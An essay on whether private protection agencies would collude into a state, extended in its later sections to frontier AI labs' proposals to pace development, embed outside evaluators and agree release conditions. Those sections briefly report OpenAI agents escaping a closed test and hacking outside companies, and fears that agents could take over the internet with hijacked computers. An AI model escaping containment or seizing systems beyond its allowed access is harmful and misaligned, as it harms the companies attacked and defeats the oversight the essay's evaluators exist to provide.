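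The choice matters because even a single industry can support either view. Eighteenth-century stockbrokers in London turned coffee houses into private clubs that made and enforced rules against fraud. New York brokers agreed in 1792 to charge a commission of at least a quarter of one percent and to give each other preference. The New York Stock Exchange, which traces its origin to that agreement, kept minimum commissions until 1975. Both groups organised themselves without a regulator, but only the New York agreement looks like a cartel from the start.

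Cowen and Sutter also complained that their critics had ignored the universality of governments. They have a point, because card networks and college football are only analogies for protection, while the protection industry itself has produced states almost everywhere.

How much the universality of states proves about arbitration networks depends on how those states arose. Suppose, for illustration, that a stateless region has a 1% chance of conquest by a neighbouring state each year and that conquered regions never become stateless again. After 500 years, fewer than one region in a hundred would still be stateless, even if no network of agencies had ever formed a cartel. The result would be the same if every region had been safe from its neighbours but had a 1% yearly chance of collapse into a cartel, so we cannot tell from the universality of states which of these happened. Powell and Stringham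 survey several accounts of how governments arose for reasons other than the public interest, and not all of them begin with cooperating agencies.

The evidence is further limited because few if any of the societies that became states had commercial agencies of the kind Friedman describes. It still counts against his proposal, because a region that avoided a cartel would also have to survive threats from its neighbours.

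### Scoring the protection industry

Caplan rated the protection industry low on almost every factor. The table compares it with card networks and college sport. Its entries for protection follow his notes, except that the last also allows for dealings with newcomers.

| Factor | Card networks | College sport | Protection agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often members deal with each other | Constantly | Weekly in season | Often within a town, rarely between towns |
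| How alike the dealings are | Nearly identical | Same rules, different opponents | Each dispute has its own facts |
| What the network itself owns | Computer, brand, advertising | Championships | Perhaps criminal files |
| Where the rules come from | Design | Design | Mostly custom |
| What a member can do alone | Almost nothing | Teach, but not sell games | Patrol, guard, check alarms |
| How easily others see cheating | Easily, if it issues a rival's card | With difficulty, if it pays players secretly | With difficulty for discounts, more easily for deals with newcomers |

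Some of these ratings clearly favour Caplan. Disputes over crimes vary too much for a central court to process them as cheaply as Visa processes payments, so agencies would save little by merging their courts. He expected perhaps ten to thirty weak networks, connected by pairwise contracts, and said this picture was as speculative as Cowen's.

Caplan's rating for rules is less well supported. He thought agencies would mostly follow inherited customs, such as fair trials and compensation for injuries, that nobody wants to renegotiate. But the more agencies compete over law, as Friedman hopes, the more rules they have to negotiate, which makes a permanent organisation more useful.

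College sport also raises doubts about how much a member's other work protects it from the threat of expulsion. A college expelled by the NCAA could still teach, do research and award degrees, which were most of what it did. But it would have lost its football income, and that was enough to make colleges follow the rules once members were willing to enforce them. The threat's strength depended on how much a member would lose in the business the network controlled, compared with what it could gain by cheating in that business. An agency that earned most of its money from alarms might likewise obey a network to keep its arbitration business, if obeying cost it little.

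Caplan's last defence is that even a complete cartel in arbitration over crimes would matter less than it seems, because such arbitration would be a small part of the protection industry. Armed guards and patrol firms would remain outside the cartel. The NCAA limited what colleges paid football players, but it never gained control of the colleges.

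## What could keep the network from becoming a state

The NCAA could never have taxed its members' students, because it was subject to courts and police. A cartel of protection agencies would have no higher authority over it, so only rival agencies, customers, or a government kept for that purpose could restrain it.

### Rival networks

Caplan pointed out in 1993 that a network industry could have more than one network. If one network expelled a price-cutter, another could admit it and gain its customers. The networks would still have to settle disputes with each other, but he thought two-party contracts would be enough with only six to twenty bargainers of similar size. There would then be no central body to punish a network that refused to collude, and a single network that tried to punish it would be carrying out what Caplan called an altruistic boycott.

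Each established network has less reason to exclude a newcomer when there are more of them to share the gain. Suppose keeping a newcomer out is worth a total of $300,000 a year to the established networks, and refusing to deal with it costs each of them $60,000. With twenty equal networks, each gains $15,000 from the exclusion, so none would pay $60,000 for it, even if its own refusal were decisive. With three equal networks, each gains $100,000, so each would refuse without any threat from the others if its own refusal were decisive. Visa and Mastercard were only two networks when they exempted each other and shut out American Express.

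The safeguard also requires rival networks to operate in the same place. Caplan expected most networks to be local, and a distant network can't help someone whose own network has become a cartel. But he was inclined to agree with Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that many territories would overlap. Cowen mentioned Caplan's point about two-party contracts in a 1994 footnote but did not answer it there.

Overlap could also shrink without any collusion. In a comment on Caplan's 2009 EconLog post, a reader named Glen argued that a large agency settles more disputes among its own customers, which is probably cheaper than dealing with another agency, so it can charge less and grow. If one customer in twenty has a dispute each year, and a dispute with another agency costs $500 more to settle, an agency serving 40% of the town pays an average of $15 a customer for such disputes, and one serving 5% pays almost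 $24. The difference is about 3% of the price of a $300 service. A well-run small agency could make up that difference, and Friedman thought very large agencies would waste more than they saved.

Rothbard writes in *For a New Liberty* (Mises Institute) that if one police force turned to extortion, its customers would switch to other forces, which would band together to put it down. This remedy requires the joint use of force that Cowen fears, so it would help little if most agencies were in the cartel.

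Mises Wire's *Does Cartelization Threaten the Feasibility of Anarcho-Capitalism?* argues that a departing member is more likely than a newcomer to break the cartel. In its example, an agency with 10% of the market leaves and cuts its prices. It already has customers, and some members may go on settling disputes with it in secret. If a second agency announces that it will not fight the first, the cartel has to exclude both, and at some point exclusion costs more than the cartel is worth. The article adds that a cartel of many agencies is hard to organise, while in a cartel of a few each member is large enough to leave safely. But the first agency to leave has to survive until a second sides with it, and it might not in a network where expulsion is ruinous.

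### Guards outside the cartel

If an arbitration cartel began to act like a state, people could still hire the guards and patrol firms that Caplan expected to stay outside it.

Stopping a tax collector is simpler than recovering a stolen television, because a guard only has to keep the collector out. If the cartel has to spend $800 on armed men to collect a $500 tax from a guarded house, it loses money on that house.

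However, in Caplan's notes, protection agencies would also do guarding and patrolling. Guards who work for cartel members would take orders from the cartel, so the safeguard requires separate guard companies that would rather defend their customers than join the collectors.

*On the Conspicuous Absence of Private Defense* (Newhard 2016) models people skilled in violence as choosing between defending producers for a fee and robbing them, depending on which pays better. If robbery pays better for most of them, the most successful robbers are likely to become states. Newhard does not settle how many would choose robbery. In a district of 1,000 households, each facing a $500 tax from the cartel, a guard company that earns $100,000 a year might change sides for $150,000. The households could outbid the cartel, since together they stand to lose $500,000, but each would rather let its neighbours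 pay.

A Mises Wire article argues that the heads of the agencies would have their own reasons to stay out of a cartel. When an ordinary cartel fails, its members go back to competing, but a cartel of armed firms would become a political body whose members plot against one another, and the losers might face violence. If it became a state, its leaders would not want to share power.

Suppose ten agency heads each earn $1 million a year, and a new state would have room for three of them at $3 million each. A head with an average chance of getting a place expects $900,000 from joining, so he stays out. The risk of being left out is least likely to discourage the heads of the three strongest agencies, who have better odds and are the most capable of founding a state. If those three go ahead together, the other seven gain little by having refused.

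### Belief in liberty

If guards and customers all thought taxation was robbery, guards would be harder to bribe and customers would be quicker to resist. Cowen dismissed relying on libertarian ideology alone as a "deus ex machina". Caplan replied that many social theorists, including David Hume and Friedrich Hayek, had thought that governments also depend on ideology. If they do, it is fair to count ideology among the things that might restrain agencies.

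Rothbard argues that people may object to a tax, but they pay it because they think the government is their legitimate ruler. If all the police forces combined into one gang, he says, the public would see them only as bandits and would resist. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $500 tax costs $5 to collect from a household that pays on demand and $800 from one that resists. Collecting from everyone is then profitable only if fewer than about 62% resist. But the cartel might frighten the rest into paying by treating the first resisters harshly, and it could also leave the most stubborn households alone.

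The figure fits Stringham and Hummel's argument in Mises Daily that a free society needs the support of a critical mass, not of everyone. They criticize most economists for considering only incentives and treating preferences as fixed, when governments that want less smoking both tax cigarettes and try to persuade people not to want them. They also argue that Friedman's model tacitly assumes a widespread aversion to taxation, since they think nothing else could explain why his agencies, which may enforce any law their customers will pay for, never collect taxes. Friedman could answer that customers would leave an agency that taxed them, but this holds only while they are free to leave.

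Caplan adds that people behave differently in different roles. Gentle people will kill for their governments, but few would kill for an employer. In the EconLog post, he predicts that if an agency tried to become the new government, most of its employees would quietly not show up for work.

He also uses the difference between roles to answer Cowen's dilemma. People give large sums to charity as private individuals but seldom run their businesses that way. The same people could therefore pay for public goods out of conviction and still, as managers, undercut a cartel for profit. A Mises Wire article describes a hypothetical in which customers pay slightly more to agencies that promise to fight cartels, but it acknowledges that most would rather let others pay. Large companies have more at stake. One that spends $1 million a year on protection and expects a cartel to raise the bill by half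 could justify paying for some resistance by itself.

A colleague told Stringham and Hummel that their thesis amounted to saying that libertarian anarchy will prevail where everyone is a libertarian anarchist. They replied that even this is disputed, because those who think a stateless society cannot last deny that a change in ideas would be enough to sustain one. Still, Friedman had offered a system that would work among people with ordinary motives, and Rothbard insists that libertarians do not expect human nature to improve. By relying on most people to regard taxes as theft, Stringham and Hummel give up part of the claim that the system would work with people as they are.

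Belief also protects better against a sudden seizure of power than against a slow one. If a network first keeps out newcomers and then divides the town into territories, customers go on paying the same monthly bill to the same company, and perhaps no one will resist when they can no longer cancel.

It is also unclear whether public opinion would move toward more government or less. According to Stringham and Hummel, Cowen later argued that libertarian reforms had made people richer and freer, and that people then wanted more government. Stringham and Hummel think wealth and education might instead make people want less, but they consider the question open.

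### Hanson's regulated private law

Hanson noticed that nobody raises the danger of civil war when discussing private schools or private medicine. People assume that something in the background keeps the peace, whoever runs the schools. He thought private law looked strong when judged on the same terms, and his compromise supplies the background:

- Private firms would enforce rights and judge disputes, and customers would choose the law they lived under.
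- A central government would stop the firms from colluding and would defend the country against invasion.

He gave both tasks to one body because fighting colluding agencies and fighting invaders seemed to require similar means, and because defence against invasion seemed especially hard to provide privately. He observed that regulation is the usual compromise between a free market and a public service in most industries, and that the main worry about private law is collusion, which antitrust deals with.

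Antitrust would be harder to apply to law than to bread. When a network refuses to arbitrate with Young Guns, the regulator has to decide whether Young Guns is an unwelcome competitor or an outlaw that ignores rulings, so it has to judge whether those rulings were fair. This would bring it close to being the single final court that Cowen expected a cartel to form around. Hanson was mainly concerned with large-scale collusion that leads to war and tyranny. A regulator that policed only that kind of collusion would rarely have to judge rulings, but it might not help Young Guns against a network in a single town.

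The government must also be able to defeat the agencies it regulates, so something must restrain the government. Stringham and Hummel quote the economist Gordon Tullock on constitutional limits: "whatever it is that enforces them is itself unbound." A second body strong enough to restrain the government would also need restraining.

The government need not be stronger than the whole industry, which makes the problem a little smaller than it looks. If ten agencies have 1,000 armed employees each, defeating all of them would take more than 10,000 soldiers. If six collude and the other four side with the government, just over 2,000 would be enough. A government of that size could not easily rule against the wishes of all ten agencies. But Hanson's government also has to repel invaders, and an army able to stop a neighbouring state would probably be far larger. Using one army for both tasks saves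 money, but it leaves the agencies unable to resist the government.

Hanson thought public opinion could keep the network from becoming a state. He expected a government limited to defence to have a lot of slack in how it ran defence, though less under futarchy, his proposal for using betting markets to choose policies. But he doubted that such a government would visibly expand into other areas if most people opposed it. If opinion always drifts towards the kind of government that exists now, he wrote, every place will eventually have that kind of government, with or without private law. If people instead judge an arrangement by how they have fared under it, good experience might make support for it stable.

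He thus relies on belief as much as Stringham and Hummel do, but he asks the public to watch for something simpler. A government with two permitted tasks plainly breaks the rule when it opens a school or passes a drug law, while a network's customers would have to notice a pattern in private contracts and refusals to arbitrate. But a public that noticed the government's violations too late would face an army.

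Friedman sees no good reason to expect political mechanisms to produce efficient or libertarian law unless everyone becomes a libertarian. This objection is weaker against Hanson's proposal than against an ordinary minimal state, because customers and agencies would choose most of the law. But it still applies to the antitrust rules, which large agencies would lobby to turn against newcomers.

Newhard argues that history has refuted limited government, since every state outgrows its founding principles. Yet he would count a stateless society as a success if it lasted a hundred years before a state returned. By that standard, a government that kept to Hanson's two tasks for a century would also be a success.

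### If a state returns anyway

In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, Friedman wrote that anarchist institutions "cannot guarantee that protectors will never become rulers", but that they reduce the protectors' power. Cowen would count even a small local cartel as a government.

Rothbard was willing to risk the state's return. If it came back, he wrote, "We would be no worse off than we are now", and the world would have had a "glorious holiday" in the meantime. Caplan, who credits the same chapter with converting him to anarcho-capitalism, calls this argument the most ridiculous in the book. He thinks Rothbard's agencies and courts could be stable once everyone expected them to last, but that if the United States government dissolved overnight, almost everyone would expect violent chaos, and that expectation would bring it about. Cowen and Sutter likewise doubt the value of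 experimenting with anarchy, because it risks chaos and a decidedly unlibertarian outcome.

Bob Murphy, another anarcho-capitalist, defended Rothbard under Caplan's post. He argued that a new state arising at home would have to start tiny. He also thought a stateless society could defend itself against foreign conquest better than a state can.

A rough calculation helps to show how much the disagreement depends on the quality of the new state. Suppose a year under the present state is worth 100 to a citizen and a year without a state is worth 120. Abolishing the state brings two years of disorder worth 40 each, and its return brings two more, so the disorder causes a total loss of 240 compared with keeping the present state. If the new state is as good as the old one, the stateless period has to last twelve years to make up for that loss. If the new state is worth only 90 a year and lasts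 fifty years, the stateless period has to last thirty-seven. If it is worth 110 a year over the same fifty years, as Murphy's argument suggests it might be, people come out ahead even if the stateless period is very short.

On these figures, the quality of the new state matters more than the disorder. A state that grew out of a cartel would start without elections, and its owners would keep whatever they collected. It would also be small, which might make it easier to leave and less able to wage large wars.

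Rothbard's main historical example, which bears on size, is Ireland. He says it lived for about a thousand years without a state. It had 80 to 100 *tuatha*, associations that landowners and craftsmen could leave for a rival, and private jurists judged disputes throughout the island. Drawing on the historian Joseph Peden, he says the Irish fought only brawls and cattle raids by European standards because they could not tax and conscript on a large scale. The *tuatha* had kings from royal families, so how stateless Ireland was is debatable. But in Rothbard's account, the English, whose state was not tiny, eventually imposed a state on Ireland by conquest. The inability to tax and conscript on a large scale, which kept Irish wars small, is therefore also a reason to doubt Murphy's claim about defence.

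What counts as "no worse off" also depends on the state people have now. In Cato Unbound, the economist Peter Leeson considered how Somalis fared after their state collapsed. That state had been a dictatorship, so even a clear improvement there would be weak evidence of what citizens of a stable democracy could gain.

The transition is least disruptive where most people already trust private protection and expect it to last, and a state is also least likely to return there. Where people expect chaos, the disorder is worse, and they are more likely to accept the first armed group that promises to end it. Rothbard's reply is therefore weakest in the societies where a state is most likely to return.

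## What AI labs propose to coordinate, and how far the comparison holds

Cowen and Sutter thought their paradox applied to any group that provides a public good for itself. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, became such a group in 2026, when the heads of several labs said AI was advancing too fast and proposed slowing down together. If one lab's model does great damage, careful rivals will suffer too, so every lab benefits from the others' caution whether or not it is cautious itself. But competitors who agree to develop models more slowly are also agreeing to produce less, as members of a cartel do.

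Cowen and Friedman argued about armed firms in a society without a state. Their reasoning applies to AI labs only where the conditions match, and several do not.

### From a conditional offer to a three-step plan

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an early promise to cooperate from OpenAI's charter. If a safety-minded rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In June 2026 OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, offered to halt development of its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival would always refuse.

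In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that use an AI model to act on their own, escaped from a closed test and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In August, the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company.

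Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

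- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
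- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed variations on the proposal, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Amodei thought an agreement on pace might need an antitrust waiver, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks soon appeared in a consumer lawsuit against the labs, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

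Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The labs have since acted mostly on their own. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was reassigning more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and will offset part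 of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The labs had meanwhile signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But an Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

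### Five kinds of cooperation

The labs' proposals cover five kinds of cooperation that ask very different things of a competitor.

The least demanding proposal is to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A lab might warn the others that a certain kind of request makes models break their safety rules. It can do so without revealing its future prices or its next release date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical warnings from coordinating pace or release dates.

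Labs could also use common tests. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have every frontier developer test its models, publish a summary and engage at least one independent evaluator to review the results. Testing alone does not give labs a common scale. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, together with other evaluations. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

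Of the labs' proposals, embedding outside evaluators is the furthest along in practice. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as off limits to them. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team may not share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

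Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with smaller assignments need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the labs for letting evaluators in but thinks their access falls short of the original promise.

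Agreed release conditions would go further, because they could stop a lab from selling a finished product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to meet set safety requirements before releasing the model or developing it further. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out four ways of stopping when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

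- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause.
- Developers hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

OpenAI's November proposal resembles the second, an agreement among developers. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Diario TI notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

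The most demanding kind is a pacing agreement, in which labs limit how fast they develop or release more capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. This is stricter than controlling when it is sold, because a lab that holds back a release can still use the model to build the next one. According to Holland & Knight, labs could limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run, and the use of AI to improve AI.

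Amodei wants a law that makes labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to develop and the lab can do nothing useful towards the next one while it waits, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations per year by 7%, and a 75-day wait by 29%. The real effect would be smaller, since the lab could keep working with its older models.

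### Two games between labs

Whether labs would keep an agreement to slow down depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do. Amodei's essays and Anthropic's June offer imply instead an assurance game, in which a lab would prefer to slow down if it could be sure its rivals would too.

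The same simple model can produce both games. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. A lab that races while its rival slows wins a prize worth 10, and the rival loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. Racing also brings a risk of a disaster in which each lab loses 100, whichever lab causes it. These figures are invented. The tables give A's expected payoff first.

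If the chance of disaster is 5% when one lab races and 8% when both do, the result is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Low risk | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −15 | −8, −8 |

Racing gets A 5 instead of 0 if B slows, and −8 instead of −15 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race, and each ends up 8 worse off than if both had slowed.

If the chances are 20% and 25%, the result is an assurance game.

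| High risk | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −30 | −25, −25 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows, because winning is not worth the added risk of disaster. If B races, A still races too, because B's racing already creates the danger and A would also lose the prize by slowing. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both race.

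Verification has a different role in each game. In the assurance game, A slows if it thinks the chance that B will slow is above one third, so evidence that B has slowed is enough, without any punishment. The need for evidence grows with the number of labs. If A has six rivals, each independently 80% likely to slow, the chance that all six do is 26%, so A races. If evaluators raise A's confidence in each rival to 95%, the chance rises to 74%, and A slows.

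In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that B has slowed does not persuade A to slow, since racing against a slow rival is A's best outcome. Verification helps only if a lab that breaks its promise faces consequences. For example, B could find out and start racing too, which would cut A's payoff from 5 to −8. A then keeps its promise if the chance that B will find out in time is above about 38%. B's threat is credible because B would rather race than be left behind. Protection agencies that threatened to expel a useful member lacked this credibility, since they would lose by carrying out the threat.

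But B has to find out while it can still catch up. If A uses a secret head start to build a model that speeds up all its later research, B may respond too late. The faster AI improves itself, the less time a rival has to respond, so the self-improvement that worries Amodei most also makes an agreement harder to sustain.

### Which game are the labs playing?

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a two-player race with four possible outcomes. Both players may pause, or both may race. Both may want to pause but fear that the other will not, as in the assurance game. Or the leader may pause while the player behind races to overtake it. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that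 there is a prize.

The simple model gives a similar result. If the prize in the high-risk table rises from 10 to 30, the payoff from racing against a slow rival is 10, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An executive or a president who believes the winner takes everything will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma even if he takes the danger seriously.

The labs may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes the low-risk figures and B the high-risk ones. A races whatever B does. B would slow down if A shared its view, but it knows that A will race, so it races too. A pacing agreement without penalties therefore holds only if every member is worried enough to slow down when the others do.

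The executives' statements are weak evidence. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow, so it too has reason to call for a joint slowdown. Slowing alone is better evidence, because a lab that always does better by racing would never do it. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay are both evidence that the labs are in an assurance game, or that they care about more than winning.

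How much the pauses count depends on what the labs gave up. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, before and after it decided on the delay, and that its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. A stock index was adding the company that day, so the blogger does not credit the essay with the whole rise. Labs may also pause for reasons of their own, such as a security failure. OpenAI's pause came in the same summer and autumn as its agents' attack, and Anthropic said it wanted better protection against theft of its models.

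### Which kinds of cooperation enforce themselves

Labs can adopt embedded evaluators without an agreement between them. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, uses it to attract recruits, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, which is the kind of response Amodei has in mind.

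But a lab that admits evaluators for its reputation mainly needs the public to see that it has them, and gains less by letting them find something embarrassing. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot, so its reports, like the law merchant's record of past trades, work only if others act on them. Business customers might well leave a lab if METR found that its models leaked their data. They have less reason to leave over a small added risk to the whole world, since each customer bears only a tiny part of it.

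Sharing vulnerabilities is partly self-enforcing. Each lab is tempted to listen and stay silent, because it gains as much from a warning whether or not it reports its own, but the others can stop warning a lab that never contributes. Two labs can also trade warnings without any wider body. Incident sharing is harder to enforce, because a lab that reveals its own accident suffers for it, and the others may never learn of an accident that it hides. An evaluator who works inside the lab and is allowed to publish makes accidents harder to hide.

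Choosing a common test is like choosing an arbitrator. Each lab gains by using the same test as the others, but prefers one that makes its own models look good or, if high scores bring restrictions, harmless. Once labs have agreed on a test, none gains much by reporting results from a different one. This agreement doesn't ensure honest reporting, however. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for a risk report that a lab couldn't game if it chose to.

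Labs are more tempted to cheat on release conditions, because everybody can see when a lab releases a model but only somebody inside can tell whether it met the conditions first. In the low-risk game, a lab that skips a safety test gains time on its rivals, so the agreement lasts only if they find out and can respond. In the high-risk game, it lasts if each lab trusts the evaluators in the others' offices.

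A limit on the pace of AI development is the hardest to enforce because cheating is profitable and easy to hide. The New Indian Express compares such a limit with arms control. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It did not cover underground tests, which they could not detect. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions.

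Anthropic's delay illustrates the problem. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus also mentioned the delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Government penalties therefore made even this voluntary slowdown easier to believe. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits, which suggests the existing ones are not good enough.

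### The labs against Cowen's four features

Cowen's four features were the need for rivals' recognition, clashing laws, force to hold the market and force against outlaws.

His account depends mostly on the first feature, which is missing among AI labs. In this respect they are more like bakers than protection agencies, because a customer who asks a model to write a program does not care whether rival labs recognise its developer. If labs refused to deal with a newcomer, its model would work as well as before, so the refusal would not let them raise their prices.

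Labs also don't need to reach a common final decision. If one lab lets its model discuss a subject that another lab's model refuses to discuss, both can keep selling. An accident at one lab may harm them all, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety, but they don't need to cooperate regularly to sell anything.

Labs also have no soldiers or police. A lab that used its models to attack a rival's computers would be committing a crime, and a government could shut it down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington intervened twice within about five weeks last summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Cowen's network was dangerous because no higher authority could restrain it, whereas the labs answer to a state that has already shown it can stop them from selling.

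Because these features are missing, a lab would lose little by being expelled, which makes a private cartel less likely but also weakens a private safety agreement. Suppose a lab would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model two months before the agreed date, and its rivals would certainly notice. If the worst they can do is stop sharing vulnerability warnings worth $50 million a year to it, the lab releases early. The second half of Cowen's dilemma fits labs better than protection agencies, because agencies have their own reasons to shun an outlaw, while a lab's customers may prefer the one that releases early.

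If one lab cheated, the others could still respond by racing, as in the low-risk game, just as firms in any industry can respond to a price cut. That threat works best when there are few firms, and Alberto thinks two American companies now dominate the frontier. This is a reason to watch the industry, but it has nothing to do with a network.

Amodei wants the state to make up for weak punishment by enforcing compliance itself. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November. In September he had argued, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, that regulation was the most effective method because it also covers labs unwilling to cooperate. Cowen's network became dangerous by acquiring its own means of punishment, whereas the labs would rely on the government's. The danger is that they might influence how the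 government uses it.

In one respect the labs raise a harder problem than the agencies did. Cowen had to explain how arbitrating disputes could lead to fixing prices, but a pacing agreement limits output from the start. If two labs slow down together, each may keep its market share while spending less on the next model, so they could want the same agreement for profit as for safety. One way to tell the motives apart is by when the limit ends. Labs that want time to make their models safe should be willing to lift it once they have shown that their safeguards work, and to let an outsider judge whether they do, while a cartel would want to keep it. By this test, release conditions tied to stated safeguards are easier to defend than a fixed limit on speed.

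### What could keep a newcomer out

Labs cannot shut out a newcomer by refusing to arbitrate with it, as the network did to Young Guns, but an agreement between labs could still put a newcomer at a disadvantage by limiting its access to computing power, evaluators or shared information.

Limits on computing power can help or hurt a newcomer, depending on how the labs write them. Suppose the leading labs each use 100 units to train a model and a newcomer uses 20. If no lab may use more than 100, the newcomer can grow fivefold and catch up. If instead each lab may raise its use by at most 50% a year, and all grow at that rate, the newcomer reaches 101 units after four years, but the leaders reach 506. The leaders stay five times its size for as long as the rule lasts, as if a cartel had assigned each lab a fixed share.

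A similar effect could favour labs that stay outside an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not benefit from American progress by copying, learning from published results and other means. Limits on American computing power would shrink that lead. Delayed releases might shrink it little or not at all, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. Amodei's main objection to a full pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so these estimates matter for whether American labs would accept an agreement without China.

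Evaluation has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If admitting evaluators and writing risk reports costs $30 million a year, a lab with revenue of $30 billion spends 0.1% of it, and a newcomer with $60 million spends half. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes this objection to Amodei's plan, arguing that big labs can absorb such costs but makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei's five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of the objection as long as the government sets that line high. Safety advocates want it lower, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

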